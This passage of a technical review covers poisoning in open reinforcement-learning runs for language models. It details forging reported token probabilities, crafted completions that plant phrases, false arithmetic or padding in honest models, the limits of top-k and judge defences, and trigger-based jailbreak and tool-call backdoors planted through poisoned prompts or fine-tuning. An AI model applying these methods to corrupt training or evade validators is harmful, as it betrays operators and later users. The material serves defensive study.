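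This choice can fail when rollouts are very old. In Li and colleagues' test with fixed initial weights, a clipped objective that used the policy from just before each batch as its reference ended at 0.0 per cent accuracy. Those rollouts were up to 40 steps old, probably much older than INTELLECT-2's.

Recomputing the probabilities also makes the trainer treat crafted text as if the policy had written it. Suppose a worker inserts a token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.001. The worker was certain to use that token, so its true probability was 1 and its correct weight is 0.001. Recomputing gives it a weight of 1, which is a thousand times too large. A truthful report would fix this, but a worker who plants text has no reason to give one, so the trainer has to separately check whether the policy could plausibly have produced each token.

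Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, describe the resulting bias by splitting the expected update into two parts. If workers really draw the next token from a distribution $q$ instead of the policy $\pi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi]=\mathbb{E}_q[\hat A]\;\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla\log\pi]+\mathrm{Cov}_q(\hat A,\nabla\log\pi)$$

The covariance is the useful signal about which tokens lead to better rewards. The other term makes the policy imitate the workers whenever the expected advantage is positive, regardless of whether their tokens are better than the alternatives. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.1 and workers choose it half the time, a constant advantage of 1 raises that token's logit in proportion to the difference, 0.4. The term is zero when $q$ and $\pi$ match.

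GRPO's advantages average to zero over a group, but the imitation term remains. Li and colleagues point out that partway through an answer, the expected advantage is positive if the text so far is leading to a correct result and negative if it contains an error. The policy therefore learns to imitate whoever wrote the successful answers.

### Systems that use the reported number

The choice between the two denominators predates open training runs. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) observes that with stale data, PPO's "old policy" could mean either the policy just before the current update or the behaviour policy, which generated the data. It proposes using the first to limit the size of each update and the second to compute the importance weight.

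AReaL, an asynchronous training system for language models, also weights each token by the ratio of its probability under a recent policy to its logged probability under the behaviour policy. A dishonest worker who logged a false probability would change this weight whether the token's advantage was positive or negative. The clip would not be affected, because it uses the recent policy instead of the logged probabilities. In its basic form, this two-policy objective does not cap the weight.

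Truncated ratios date back at least to IMPALA, a 2018 system that trained game-playing agents on many machines at once. Its actors sent a central learner their action probabilities along with each trajectory. The learner used these probabilities to compute ratios, which a correction called V-trace capped. The operator of such a system controls all the machines, so it has no reason to expect forged probabilities. Workers cannot misreport probabilities in the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, where the nodes share only prompts and completions.

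After INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect moved prime-rl to formulas that use the behaviour policy's probabilities. One version multiplied the advantage, whether positive or negative, by the ratio up to a fixed cap. The current default, which Prime Intellect calls Importance Policy Optimization, discards a token if its current probability and its rollout probability differ by more than 0.1, and does not cap the ratio.

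This rule limits forgery on common tokens but not on rare ones. The table shows how far a worker could understate a probability without losing the token.

| Token's current probability | Lowest report the rule accepts | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.05 | just above 0 | no limit |

A worker could make a token with a probability of 0.01 count 100 times too much by reporting 0.0001. The sign of the advantage would determine whether the update made the token more or less likely. The loss also penalizes large ratios, but at the default setting and with an advantage of 1, the penalty's effect on that token is about 10,000 times weaker than the effect of the forged probability. A worker could also report a number outside the accepted range to remove a token from the main part of the update.

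None of this is a security problem while the operator runs its own inference servers. But anyone who used the current default in an open run would need to check or replace the probabilities workers report.

### How far honest numbers disagree

A validator can't require a worker's reported token probabilities to match its own exactly, so the size of honest errors determines how far a worker can falsify them without being caught. Yao and colleagues compared vLLM and FSDP on identical weights and found some tokens that one program gave a probability of about 1 and the other about 0.

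Such cases are rare. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports small average differences in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the largest gap in a batch could approach 1.0. The paper measures gaps between the logarithms of probabilities, so a gap of 1.0 means that one program's probability is about 2.7 times the other's.

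Even honest errors can damage training, whichever denominator the trainer uses. In one of that paper's experiments, training reward stayed around 0.93 when the two programs matched exactly. With ordinary vLLM rollouts, it fell to about 0.4 when the trainer used the engine's reported probabilities. When the trainer recomputed them, reward also fell to about 0.4, partly recovered and later fell to nearly zero. The most successful correction combined truncated weights with a rule that discards whole answers when the mismatch is too large, and its reward closely tracked that of the exact-match run. But this correction needs the engine's reported probabilities, so workers could forge them in an open run that adopted it for stability.

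Fanucci and El Hassani measured the average mismatch in a 9-billion-parameter model, leaving out tokens the model was almost certain about. Between honest machines, turning one program's distribution into the other's meant moving 0.4 to 1.2 per cent of the probability, depending on the numerical precision of the final layer. Storing the weights in eight bits raised this to 3.2 per cent.

A single tolerance for every token would therefore be too loose or too strict. If a validator accepted any log-probability gap up to 1.0, a worker could shift every ratio by a factor of 2.7 and still pass. A much lower limit would reject honest workers for an occasional token with a large gap.

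Limiting the average gap as well would greatly reduce how much a dishonest worker could distort the ratios. If the average gap could not exceed 0.01 over a 1,000-token answer, the worker could triple the ratio for about nine tokens, provided it reported the rest exactly. That might be enough to affect a short, recurring phrase. Under the same limit, the worker could change GSPO's ratio, which covers the whole answer, by only about 1 per cent.

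The tolerance could also depend on how certain the model is. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) found that honest errors are similar in size for likely and unlikely tokens when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.99 and reporting 0.006 instead of 0.01 both reduce the probability by about 40 per cent. But the log-odds change by 4.2 for the likely token and by only 0.5 for the unlikely one, so the false report on the likely token is far more suspicious. Killian therefore caps the ratio more tightly for likely tokens. A validator could set its tolerances the same way, though this would need testing against deliberate forgery.

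### Checking the reports or doing without them

Grail's validators compare the reported probabilities with those of the correct version of the model. They already run the text through that model to check the hidden states, and the same calculation produces the probabilities, so this check adds little computation. Templar Research gives no numerical tolerance for it.

The validators sometimes check only certain token positions in the rollouts they sample. As with other kinds of cheating on grail, a trusted miner could submit forged probabilities for one window before failing a check. Templar Research's post doesn't explain whether the trainer computes the GSPO ratio from the miners' probabilities or its own. If it uses its own, a false report doesn't affect the update, and the check only identifies miners who ran the wrong model.

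Fanucci and El Hassani call reported probabilities "an attack surface" and propose a method that never uses them. It uses the seeded Gumbel noise that can also be used to check whether a worker redrew its samples. At each position, the trainer adds the same noise to its own logits to find the token its current policy would have sampled. If that token differs from the worker's, the trainer reinforces or discourages its own token but keeps the worker's text as context. If the worker follows the rules, each of the trainer's tokens is a random draw from the current policy, so the expected imitation term is zero apart from small errors. The trainer doesn't need information about which version of the weights or which hardware the worker used.

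In a small test with badly mismatched rollouts and a high learning rate, two uncorrected runs collapsed at steps 41 and 44. Two runs with the substitution method stayed stable and ended with rewards of 0.82 and 0.81. A correction with access to the true probabilities did slightly better, at 0.84 and 0.82. But with a more realistic eight-bit generator and a lower learning rate, substitution scored about 0.05 below uncorrected training over 120 steps.

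Fanucci and El Hassani also used the method on Reliquary, an open network on Bittensor, from 22 October to 2 November 2026. The trainer made 158 updates to a 9-billion-parameter model, using 15.75 billion tokens from 161 accounts. It replaced 1.21 per cent of the tokens, and the model improved on all eight held-out benchmarks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, rose from 17.3 to 43.6 per cent. There was no comparison run without substitution, so the results show that the method works on an open network but not how much it contributed to the improvement.

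Removing the reported probabilities stops workers from forging them, but workers can still bias the rollouts in other ways. Reliquary excludes a rollout from training if fewer than 90 per cent of its less predictable tokens match the trainer's picks, so a worker has some room to break the rules. Because the worker's tokens stay in the context for later picks and it can calculate the noise for the whole answer in advance, it could look for small changes that steer the text towards a version it prefers. It could also withhold a whole group after seeing the result, though it would lose its pay for that group.

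## Can crafted completions alone teach honest models unwanted behaviour?

In small experiments, crafted completions alone have taught honest models unwanted behaviour. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev and colleagues trained sets of four models that shared their completions, with one dishonest node in each set. The dishonest node taught the other three to insert a phrase, state false sums, call an unneeded code library and write at needless length. It sent only text, and the honest nodes scored that text correctly. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a revised version followed in the Findings of ACL 2026, the proceedings of a computational-linguistics conference.

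### One score for every token

GRPO multiplies every token of a completion by the same advantage. If the attacker has added some text to a working solution, the completion contributes

$$\hat A_i\left(\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{solution}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\;+\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{insert}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right)$$

to the update. When the final answer is correct and other completions in the group fail, $\hat A_i$ is positive, and the trainer reinforces the insert along with the solution. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO gives every token of a completion identical credit whenever the only reward comes at the end.

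In honest data, a pointless phrase appears in both right and wrong answers, so the updates that make it more likely roughly cancel those that make it less likely, and it does little harm. The attacker puts the phrase only in correct answers, so the updates no longer cancel.

The importance ratio doesn't help either, because each node computes it entirely from its own model's probabilities, as if that model had generated the attacker's text.

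### The four attacks

Each node held a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model or its coding version. Each iteration used a batch of 32 prompts with 12 completions each, and the dishonest node supplied 96 of the 384 completions. The nodes made one update per batch. Blagoev and colleagues used five random seeds. Most of the attacks used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The library attack used OpenMathInstruct, where the model writes a short Python program that prints the answer. Correct answers received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0.

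The attack success rate is the share of the honest models' outputs that show the attacker's behaviour, measured on problems held out of training.

| Unwanted behaviour | Arrangement | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase in the reasoning | Horizontal | Nearly 100% success by about iteration 40 |
| False arithmetic | Vertical | About 90% success |
| Calls to an unneeded code library | Horizontal | Just over 50% success |
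| Needless length | Vertical | Answers more than doubled in length |

The phrase had nothing to do with the problems, so the attacker could add it to any answer. The attacker sent 3,840 completions over 40 iterations. In about the first 15 iterations, the honest models often wrote the phrase with a word or two wrong. In a more extreme test, the attacker put a string of nonsense words at the start of every sentence to show that the inserted text could be anything.

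The false-arithmetic attack was more closely tied to the task. The attacker wanted the models to write that two plus two, or two times two, makes five. It picked problems whose solutions contain one of those calculations and wrote answers that state the false result. In Blagoev and colleagues' example, the answer then uses the true value, so it ends correctly and earns the full reward. Half of each group consisted of such answers and the other half of text that earned no reward, the mixture that gives a vertical attacker the most influence over the models.

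The honest models learned the false sum but didn't always learn to ignore it afterwards. In one published output, a model used the five in the rest of the calculation and got the problem wrong. Accuracy fell markedly on problems that involve these calculations but did not change significantly on others. The affected problems are rare in GSM8K, so a trainer who watched only average accuracy could easily miss the drop.

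The success rates for false arithmetic and for the library depend on strict counting rules. Blagoev and colleagues excluded answers that contained neither calculation, and they counted an answer that made two plus two equal three as a failure for the attacker. The library attack counted as a success only if the program successfully ran the attacker's function. Honest models often imported the library without using it, or called a function that it didn't contain, and neither counted. Importing a Python package can itself run the package's code, so a rate of just over 50 per cent may understate the danger of a hostile package.

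Whether the behaviour lowers reward probably explains part of the difference in success. An irrelevant phrase leaves the answer intact, so the honest models' own training doesn't discourage it. A call to a function that doesn't exist breaks the program, and the resulting reward of zero discourages the call. The honest models' rewards fell significantly under the library attack and slightly under the phrase attack. Blagoev and colleagues had defined their attacker as one who leaves rewards intact, and the library attack didn't fully meet that condition.

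Needless length is harder to call an error, because the longer answers were still correct. The harm is the extra cost of running the model, and Blagoev and colleagues class the attack as a denial of service. The experiments capped the prompt and answer together at 1,024 tokens. Raising the cap to 1,280 or 1,536 did not make the answers much longer, so the cap was not the main limit on their length.

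### Larger models and weaker attackers

With Qwen2.5 models of 3 billion parameters, success rates still passed 50 per cent within 20 iterations, but most of the attacks took longer to succeed. Blagoev and colleagues attribute the delay to the larger models' better answers, which reduce the advantage of the attacker's completions. The library attack again fell short, perhaps because the larger models corrected the behaviour quickly. The length attack worked much better than it had on the smaller models. The two model sizes are too close together to establish a trend for models with tens of billions of parameters.

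Reducing the attacker's share of the completions stopped the horizontal attacks but not the vertical one, and the false-arithmetic attack suggests a further reason why. Honest workers rarely meet a problem that needs the targeted calculation, so they supply few counterexamples. A handful of groups from the attacker can therefore dominate what the policy learns about that calculation, whereas an attacker who wants a phrase in every answer has to outweigh every honest answer without it. A vertical attacker loses much of this advantage if the run assigns prompts, as INTELLECT-2 did, because the attacker must then wait for suitable problems.

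The main attacks also assume that the attacker knows the correct answers. That is realistic in a network where each node scores completions itself, as INTELLECT-2's workers did, because every node then needs the answer key. If the key were private, an attacker could use a stronger model to solve the problems. The group arithmetic suggests that hiding the answers helps most once the policy is already good. If the attacker supplies a quarter of each group and its solver is right 90 per cent of the time, the net push on the attacker's texts is about 0.27 when honest workers succeed 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0.31 with the key. When honest workers succeed 80 per cent of the time, the push is 0.05 instead of 0.10.

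### Text the model could have written

A KL penalty is commonly used to keep a policy from drifting away from its starting model. Blagoev and colleagues tested the phrase attack with penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.1. The penalty gave minimal protection and slowed honest learning, because it penalises useful changes as well as unwanted ones.

They also considered discarding completions with unusually high or low rewards, an idea from federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own data. They rejected it because an untrained model depends on its rare successes to learn early on, and the filter would discard these as outliers.

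Their first real defence checks whether the model could have produced each token. Many systems use top-k sampling, which draws the next token only from the $k$ most likely candidates. If all nodes hold the same weights, an honest node can run a submitted completion through its own model once and check that every token was among the candidates at its position. This check stopped the phrase and library attacks, but not the false arithmetic or the needless length.

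The check catches an irrelevant phrase because its first word doesn't belong in a maths solution and so falls outside the top $k$. After "two plus two equals", the digit five is unlikely, but it is still a number, and a small model may well rank it among its top $k$ candidates. In the first version of the paper, the check caught 100 per cent of completions with the phrase but only 21.5 per cent of those with the false sum. Padding also passes because it is made of ordinary sentences.

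INTELLECT-2's and grail's checks on token probabilities work on a similar principle, so they probably have a similar weakness, and their proofs of computation don't rule out crafted text. Blagoev and colleagues recommend a stricter check that combines seeded sampling with arithmetic that gives identical results on every machine, but they did not implement it.

The check also has to work from the first iteration. It compares a completion with what the current model would write, and a model that has already learned the phrase will assign it a high probability. If an attacker got enough completions past the check early on, later ones could go undetected, and honest nodes would be sending the phrase too. Grail's trainer learned from trusted miners' rollouts before validators had finished checking them, so crafted completions could influence the model before being caught.

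### A second model as judge

When nodes train different models, an improbable token proves nothing, because another model may have had good reason to choose it. For this case, Blagoev and colleagues had a separate language model read each incoming completion and decide whether it was correct, relevant and free of malicious content. The verdict multiplies the reward:

$$r_i=r_{\text{verifiable}}\times r_{\text{judge}}$$

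A rejected completion stays in the group with a reward of 0. In a horizontal group where some honest answers succeed, it gets a negative advantage, and the policy learns to avoid the phrase. In a vertical attacker's group, the judge may reject every successful answer, in which case all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

The revised experiments used a judge with 14 billion parameters. The results of the two defences were as follows.

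| Unwanted behaviour | Top-k check | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | Stopped | Stopped |
| Unneeded library | Stopped | Stopped |
| False arithmetic | Not stopped | Attack ran until about iteration 50 |
| Needless length | Not stopped | Not stopped |

*Hail to the Thief* claims, in the abstract in its conference record, that the defences prevent every attack except the one on length. This overstates how well they work. The top-k check doesn't prevent the false arithmetic. The judge does, but it took about 50 iterations, and the first version of the paper reported that this attack could pass 50 per cent success after only 20. A run that ended at iteration 40, or a checkpoint published then, could still produce the false sum. The original abstract made an even stronger claim, that stop rates of up to 100 per cent made the attack impossible.

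The earlier tests used a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which blocked 91.7 per cent of completions containing the phrase and 95.2 per cent of those containing the false sum. Blagoev and colleagues say in their summary of that version that they did not use the judge successfully on code, so the revised results on the library attack are a clear improvement.

A high detection rate per completion can still let some of an attack through. If a vertical group has six poisoned answers and six worthless ones, and the judge misses 4.8 per cent of poisoned answers independently, at least one gets through in about a quarter of such groups. When only one gets through, it is the only success among the 12 answers, so its advantage is about 3.3 instead of the 1 it would have without a judge. After subtracting the penalty on the rejected answers that contain the same false sum, the average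 push towards the habit is about 8 per cent of what it would be without a judge. That is a large reduction, but an attack that continues for many iterations may still have some effect.

The more serious harm is to honest workers. The 14B judge accepted only 74.75 per cent of their correct solutions, so it rejected about one in four, and GRPO then discourages those answers. If honest workers solve 80 per cent of problems, the average advantage of a correct answer falls from 0.50 to 0.30, and each wrongly rejected answer gets an advantage of −1.22, the same as a wrong answer. If the judge also rejects one valid style of solution more often than another, the policy will drift towards the style it accepts more often, much as it would if a worker were withholding samples.

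The judge's verdicts depended on its prompt and sampling settings. Blagoev and colleagues had it write its criticisms before giving a one-word decision, because asking for the decision alone worked poorly on some tasks. Always taking the judge's most likely next token also worked very poorly, while sampling from too many candidate tokens let attacks through by chance. They avoided asking the judge to rank completions because, early in training, a poisoned but fluent answer would rank above the honest models' gibberish.

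This judge was also about nine times the size of the models it protected. Blagoev and colleagues note that the method needs a judge that is already good at the task, and an open run trying to produce a leading model may not have one. A model trained specifically to check reasoning might need less compute. *TraceGuard* (2026) trains an auditor to mark the unsupported steps in a piece of reasoning, penalising it for both false alarms and missed steps. It reports better robustness against two kinds of attack while remaining useful on benign reasoning. As far as the published work shows, no one has tested whether it would reject fewer honest rollouts in an open run.

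Having the policy judge its own inputs would avoid the need for a second model, but this failed completely. Early in training, the 1.5B models seldom answered yes or no, and later they answered yes to everything. Training rewarded the policy for solving problems but not for judging well, and a poisoned answer with a full reward looked worth accepting. Blagoev and colleagues also tried letting the models criticise and rewrite incoming completions. Some learned to remove the unwanted text, while others copied it into their rewrites and learned it that way.

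### Scoring parts of an answer

If the problem is that a whole answer gets one score, the natural remedy is to score its parts. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this as future work, to penalise an injected phrase without penalising the sound reasoning around it. Many papers already study how to assign credit to parts of an answer, mostly to improve learning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, added 22 papers to an earlier list of 47 in its July 2026 update. However, many of these methods would not stop this attack.

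Some methods keep the answer's overall advantage and only redistribute it. The method in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives tokens different weights, but the verdict on the whole answer still sets the direction of the update. It might therefore reinforce the phrase in a correct answer less than before, but it would not penalise it. Other methods look for mistakes only in failed answers, so they would never inspect a poisoned answer that ends correctly. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes one, VPPO, that finds the first wrong step in a failed rollout, rewards what came before it and penalises the rest.

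Step scores can also be combined back into a single number. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares each step of a GSM8K answer with the reference solution and uses the share of correct steps as a reward, alone or mixed with the final-answer reward. If the two count equally and one of four steps contains the false sum, the poisoned answer gets 0.875 instead of 1. In a vertical group where the other half gets 0, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the poisoned answers an advantage of exactly +1, the same as without the deduction. A length penalty fails in the same way inside a group that the attacker controls, though it would still discourage long answers in honest groups.

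A more promising approach estimates how each part of an answer changes the chance of success. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one version in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They cut each completion at five points, had the model continue several times from each, and counted how many continuations reached the right answer. A segment's credit is the change in success rate from its start to its end.

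Suppose a correct answer has an advantage of +1, and the chance of success is 50 per cent both before and after an inserted phrase. The phrase's own credit is zero because it did not change the chance of success. In the version that Singh and colleagues mainly tested, the trainer adds this credit to the ordinary advantage, so the phrase still gets +1. In another version, the change in success rate replaces the advantage, so the phrase gets zero and training would neither encourage nor discourage it. In principle, this would stop training from reinforcing an attacker's phrase merely because it appears in a correct answer, but only if the cuts fall just before and just after the phrase. With five fixed cuts, a phrase usually shares a segment with useful reasoning and therefore shares its credit.

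False arithmetic should be easier to catch this way. If stating the false sum lowers the chance of success from 80 to 30 per cent, the segment's credit is −0.5. If the trainer replaces the advantage with this credit, the false sum gets −0.5. If the trainer adds the credit to an advantage of +1, the false sum still gets +0.5.

With four continuations at each cut, Singh and colleagues found that the continuations made up 91 per cent of all generated tokens, or about ten tokens for every token of the answers themselves. An open run would have to generate the continuations on trusted machines or verify them separately, which defeats the purpose of handing generation to outsiders. When both methods had the same number of tokens, a 1.5B model trained with these scores ended 14.3 percentage points lower in accuracy than one trained with plain GRPO. With equal training time, the gap was 7.8 points.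 Using a single continuation at each cut reduced the gap at equal tokens to 6.8 points. These experiments measured accuracy on honest data and did not test how well the method resists poisoning.

A learned step scorer, called a process reward model, takes less compute to run but gives the attacker another target. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such scorers can be biased and exploited, unlike a rule that checks the final answer, and tries to combine the two. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that leading process reward models could give high scores to flawed reasoning. Process reward models may also make the length attack easier. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that some ways of rewarding individual steps led models to inflate the number of steps, even without an attacker.

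### How far the results carry

The experiments gave the attacker favourable conditions. The attacker submitted a quarter of all completions, a large share for one party, though grail's fastest miners show that it is plausible. The honest models also started as base models that produced mostly gibberish and struggled with the required format. The attacker's completions were therefore among the few successes in the batch, and the honest models partly learned the task from them. A horizontal attacker would have a much smaller advantage in a run like INTELLECT-2, which begins with a model that already reasons well.

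The number of iterations also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Blagoev and colleagues used $2\times10^{-5}$, while Singh and colleagues' main experiments used $10^{-6}$, a twentieth as much, on models of similar size. Learning the behaviour could therefore take far more than 40 iterations with other training settings, which would give validators more time to notice.

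The tests also favoured the defences because none of the attackers adapted to the check it faced. An attacker that knew about the top-k check could write a phrase using only words that the model ranks highly, and one that knew about the judge could try to manipulate it with text inside the completion. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and leave it to later work. They also plan to study subliminal learning, in which text that looks harmless carries a trait from one model to another. A judge reading for malicious content or a check on unlikely words would find nothing obvious in such text.

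No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, and follow-up work has studied other questions. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to the poisoning of preference data, because GRPO uses no outside preference labels. It cites the attack by Blagoev and colleagues but doesn't analyse it, since it assumes a central pipeline and a trusted compute provider. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies an attacker who controls one stage of the model during supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from fixed example answers. This attacker interferes with the computation directly and doesn't need to submit crafted completions.

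Answers on grail became shorter after miners tampered with their completions, which is the closest thing to confirmation outside the laboratory. However, Templar Research didn't isolate how much of the change came from the altered text and how much from the trainer's preference for short answers.

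## Can poisoned reinforcement-learning data plant a behaviour that appears only on a trigger?

Experiments published in 2026 show that an attacker who can write some of the training prompts can plant a behaviour in a language model that appears only on a trigger. A worker who only answers assigned prompts has less control over the training data, and nobody appears to have tested whether such a worker could do the same.

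The phrase that Blagoev and colleagues planted turned up in nearly every answer, so anyone who read a few outputs would have noticed it. A backdoor stays out of sight until its trigger is in the input. The group arithmetic gives the conditions under which GRPO teaches one. Suppose a share $f$ of the training prompts contains the trigger, and a share $p$ of the completions for those prompts shows the behaviour. Completions that show it earn the reward at rate $s_b$, and the others at rate $s_0$. The average push towards the behaviour on triggered prompts is then

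$$f\,\frac{p(1-p)(s_b-s_0)}{\sigma_r}$$

Training reinforces the triggered behaviour only if the trigger appears in a training prompt, some completion shows the behaviour, and the behaviour helps earn the reward. The policy may sample such completions itself, or an attacker may write them. For the behaviour to stay hidden, it must also earn no extra reward on prompts without the trigger.

### Poisoned human feedback

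The first backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning for language models poisoned human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The policy then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2024) tampered with the comparisons so that the policy complied with harmful requests when a chosen word appeared. *RLHFPoison* (2024) used a similar method to make answers much longer when a trigger appeared. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes both attacks as forerunners of its own.

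The reward model makes this kind of attack harder. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* allows a fairly direct comparison, because its experiments flipped preferences in the same dataset for training with and without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model because it trains the policy directly on pairs of answers. On a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, flipping 2 per cent of the pairs was enough for DPO to reach 100 per cent attack success. When the pairs were used to train a reward model instead, flipping 5 per cent of them had no meaningful effect on the policy. Poisoning the fine-tuning data took far fewer examples, with 90 harmful answers among 24,500 examples giving over 90 per cent success before any preference training.

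The likely reason is that a poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the policy writes one, and a policy trained to refuse rarely writes one. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studies a related method, in which the trainer samples several answers and keeps the one the reward model ranks highest. It estimates that an attacker who poisoned only the reward model would probably succeed only if the clean model already mentioned the target entity in more than 5.3 per cent of its samples. Consistent with this, *Sequential Data Poisoning* brought out the backdoor by poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the reward model, but poisoning either one alone was not enough.

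Models differ greatly in how easily they pick up a backdoor. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models, mainly using DPO. They altered 3 per cent of a preference dataset to make models mention a chosen company, politician or political topic when a trigger appeared. The average rise in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The rise was 66.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 12.0 for the 13-billion-parameter version, but the larger Qwen-1.5 model was more vulnerable than the smaller one. Triggers that were not in the poisoned data also activated the backdoor.

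A worker in a run like INTELLECT-2 can't use any of these routes, because a rule computes the reward and there are no comparisons to flip.

### Poisoned prompts and an honest verifier

Guo and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can still be poisoned when it doesn't use human preferences. They added 200 prompts, with reference answers, to the training set without changing the verifier. Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request so that a model that refuses loses the reward for the problem. Because the verifier checks only the answer to the problem, it rewards the model for complying with the harmful request.

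The attack relies on behaviour that safety training has made rare but not eliminated. Guo and colleagues found that a model that normally refuses will sometimes comply if sampled often enough. Reinforcement learning then makes those compliant answers more common, and the trigger links them to a particular kind of input.

They tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming, using GRPO with eight completions per prompt. The 200 prompts made up 1.5 to 2.4 per cent of the training data, depending on the task. The table gives the mathematics results in per cent.

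| Model | Triggered attack success, clean training | Triggered attack success, poisoned training | Safety score without trigger, clean training | Safety score without trigger, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5 | 74.4 | 32.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6 | 67.1 | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2 | 64.3 | 37.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7 | 73.2 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.7 | 75.7 | 22.6 | 22.1 |

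Across the three tasks, the average success rate of attacks using the trigger was 69 per cent after poisoned training and 15 per cent after clean training. Guo and colleagues report an average fall of 73 per cent in safety performance, but it isn't clear how they calculated that from their table. They also counted an attack as successful if any of eight attempts produced a harmful answer, so the 69 per cent average is compatible with a success rate of about 14 per cent per attempt.

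Without the trigger, there were few signs of the attack. Safety scores were within 0.6 points of those for clean training in all 15 comparisons, and scores on the ordinary tasks were within 1.4 points. Overall reward and entropy also looked normal during training.

Most of the trigger's effect came from the poisoned training, but the trigger is a long set of instructions and also worked to a small extent as a jailbreak by itself. On one benchmark, adding it to harmful requests raised the success rate against the unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B from 2 to 18 per cent. With the trigger, the success rate against the poisoned version was 59 per cent.

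The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share. Success stayed about the same when Guo and colleagues kept the 200 poisoned prompts and changed the amount of clean data. They had chosen these prompts by trying candidates on other models and keeping those on which the wanted behaviour sometimes appeared along with a correct answer. Without that filter, success on three benchmarks fell from 59 to 9 per cent, from 65 to 33 per cent and from 72 to 26 per cent. The filter matters because a group of answers with no rewarded answer provides no training signal. If the policy produces a rewarded answer to a prompt 1 per cent of the time, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight contain one. At 20 per cent, about 83 per cent do.

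Guo and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning on 200 examples to plant a jailbreak backdoor in the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tried four defences on each version.

| Measure (%) | Fine-tuning backdoor | Reinforcement-learning backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered success, familiar kinds of request | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Triggered success, harmful agent and coding tasks | 38.9 | 81.9 |
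| Safety score without trigger (33.6 before the attack) | 25.5 | 32.1 |
| Success against an optimised safety suffix (RPO) | 77.5 | 61.5 |
| Success against a written safety reminder | 68.0 | 56.5 |
| Success against replacing suspicious tokens (CleanGen) | 28.5 | 57.0 |
| Success against retraining for internal consistency (CROW) | 23.5 | 61.0 |

Fine-tuning matched the reinforcement-learning attack with only about 50 examples, but it damaged the model's ordinary safety enough for a standard test to detect. CleanGen and CROW, the two defences designed for backdoors, also worked much better against fine-tuning than against the reinforcement-learning attack. Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes the model memorise pairs of prompts and responses, while reinforcement learning changes how it decides whether to comply. The reinforcement-learning backdoor spread more widely to agent and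 coding tasks, which supports that explanation but doesn't prove it. Their RLHF attack, modelled on Rando and Tramèr's with 5 per cent of the comparisons poisoned, produced the weakest backdoor of the three methods.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge two practical limits of the attack. Its trigger is long, so even when disguised it is easier to search for than a single word, and the attack so far works only for jailbreaks.

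### Why GRPO's lack of preference labels doesn't settle it

*Sequential Data Poisoning* calls GRPO robust to preference poisoning. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' result because the two works consider different attackers. The attacker in *Sequential Data Poisoning* changes the labels in an existing dataset, while Guo and colleagues' attacker supplies new prompts with correct reference answers. The argument for robustness is sound for changed labels but doesn't cover new prompts.

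If a developer gives GRPO scores from a reward model instead of a rule, flipped preferences could affect the policy again, though the attacker would face the same difficulty getting the triggered behaviour through the reward model.

### Clean training that strengthens a dormant behaviour

An attacker may not need to tamper with the reinforcement-learning data. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to teach them to call an outside tool that the attacker runs. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time, so a test at that stage would probably have missed it. Reinforcement learning with clean data and an unmodified reward function then raised the success rate to 40–98 per cent on inputs like those in training and 13–30 per cent on held-out ones.

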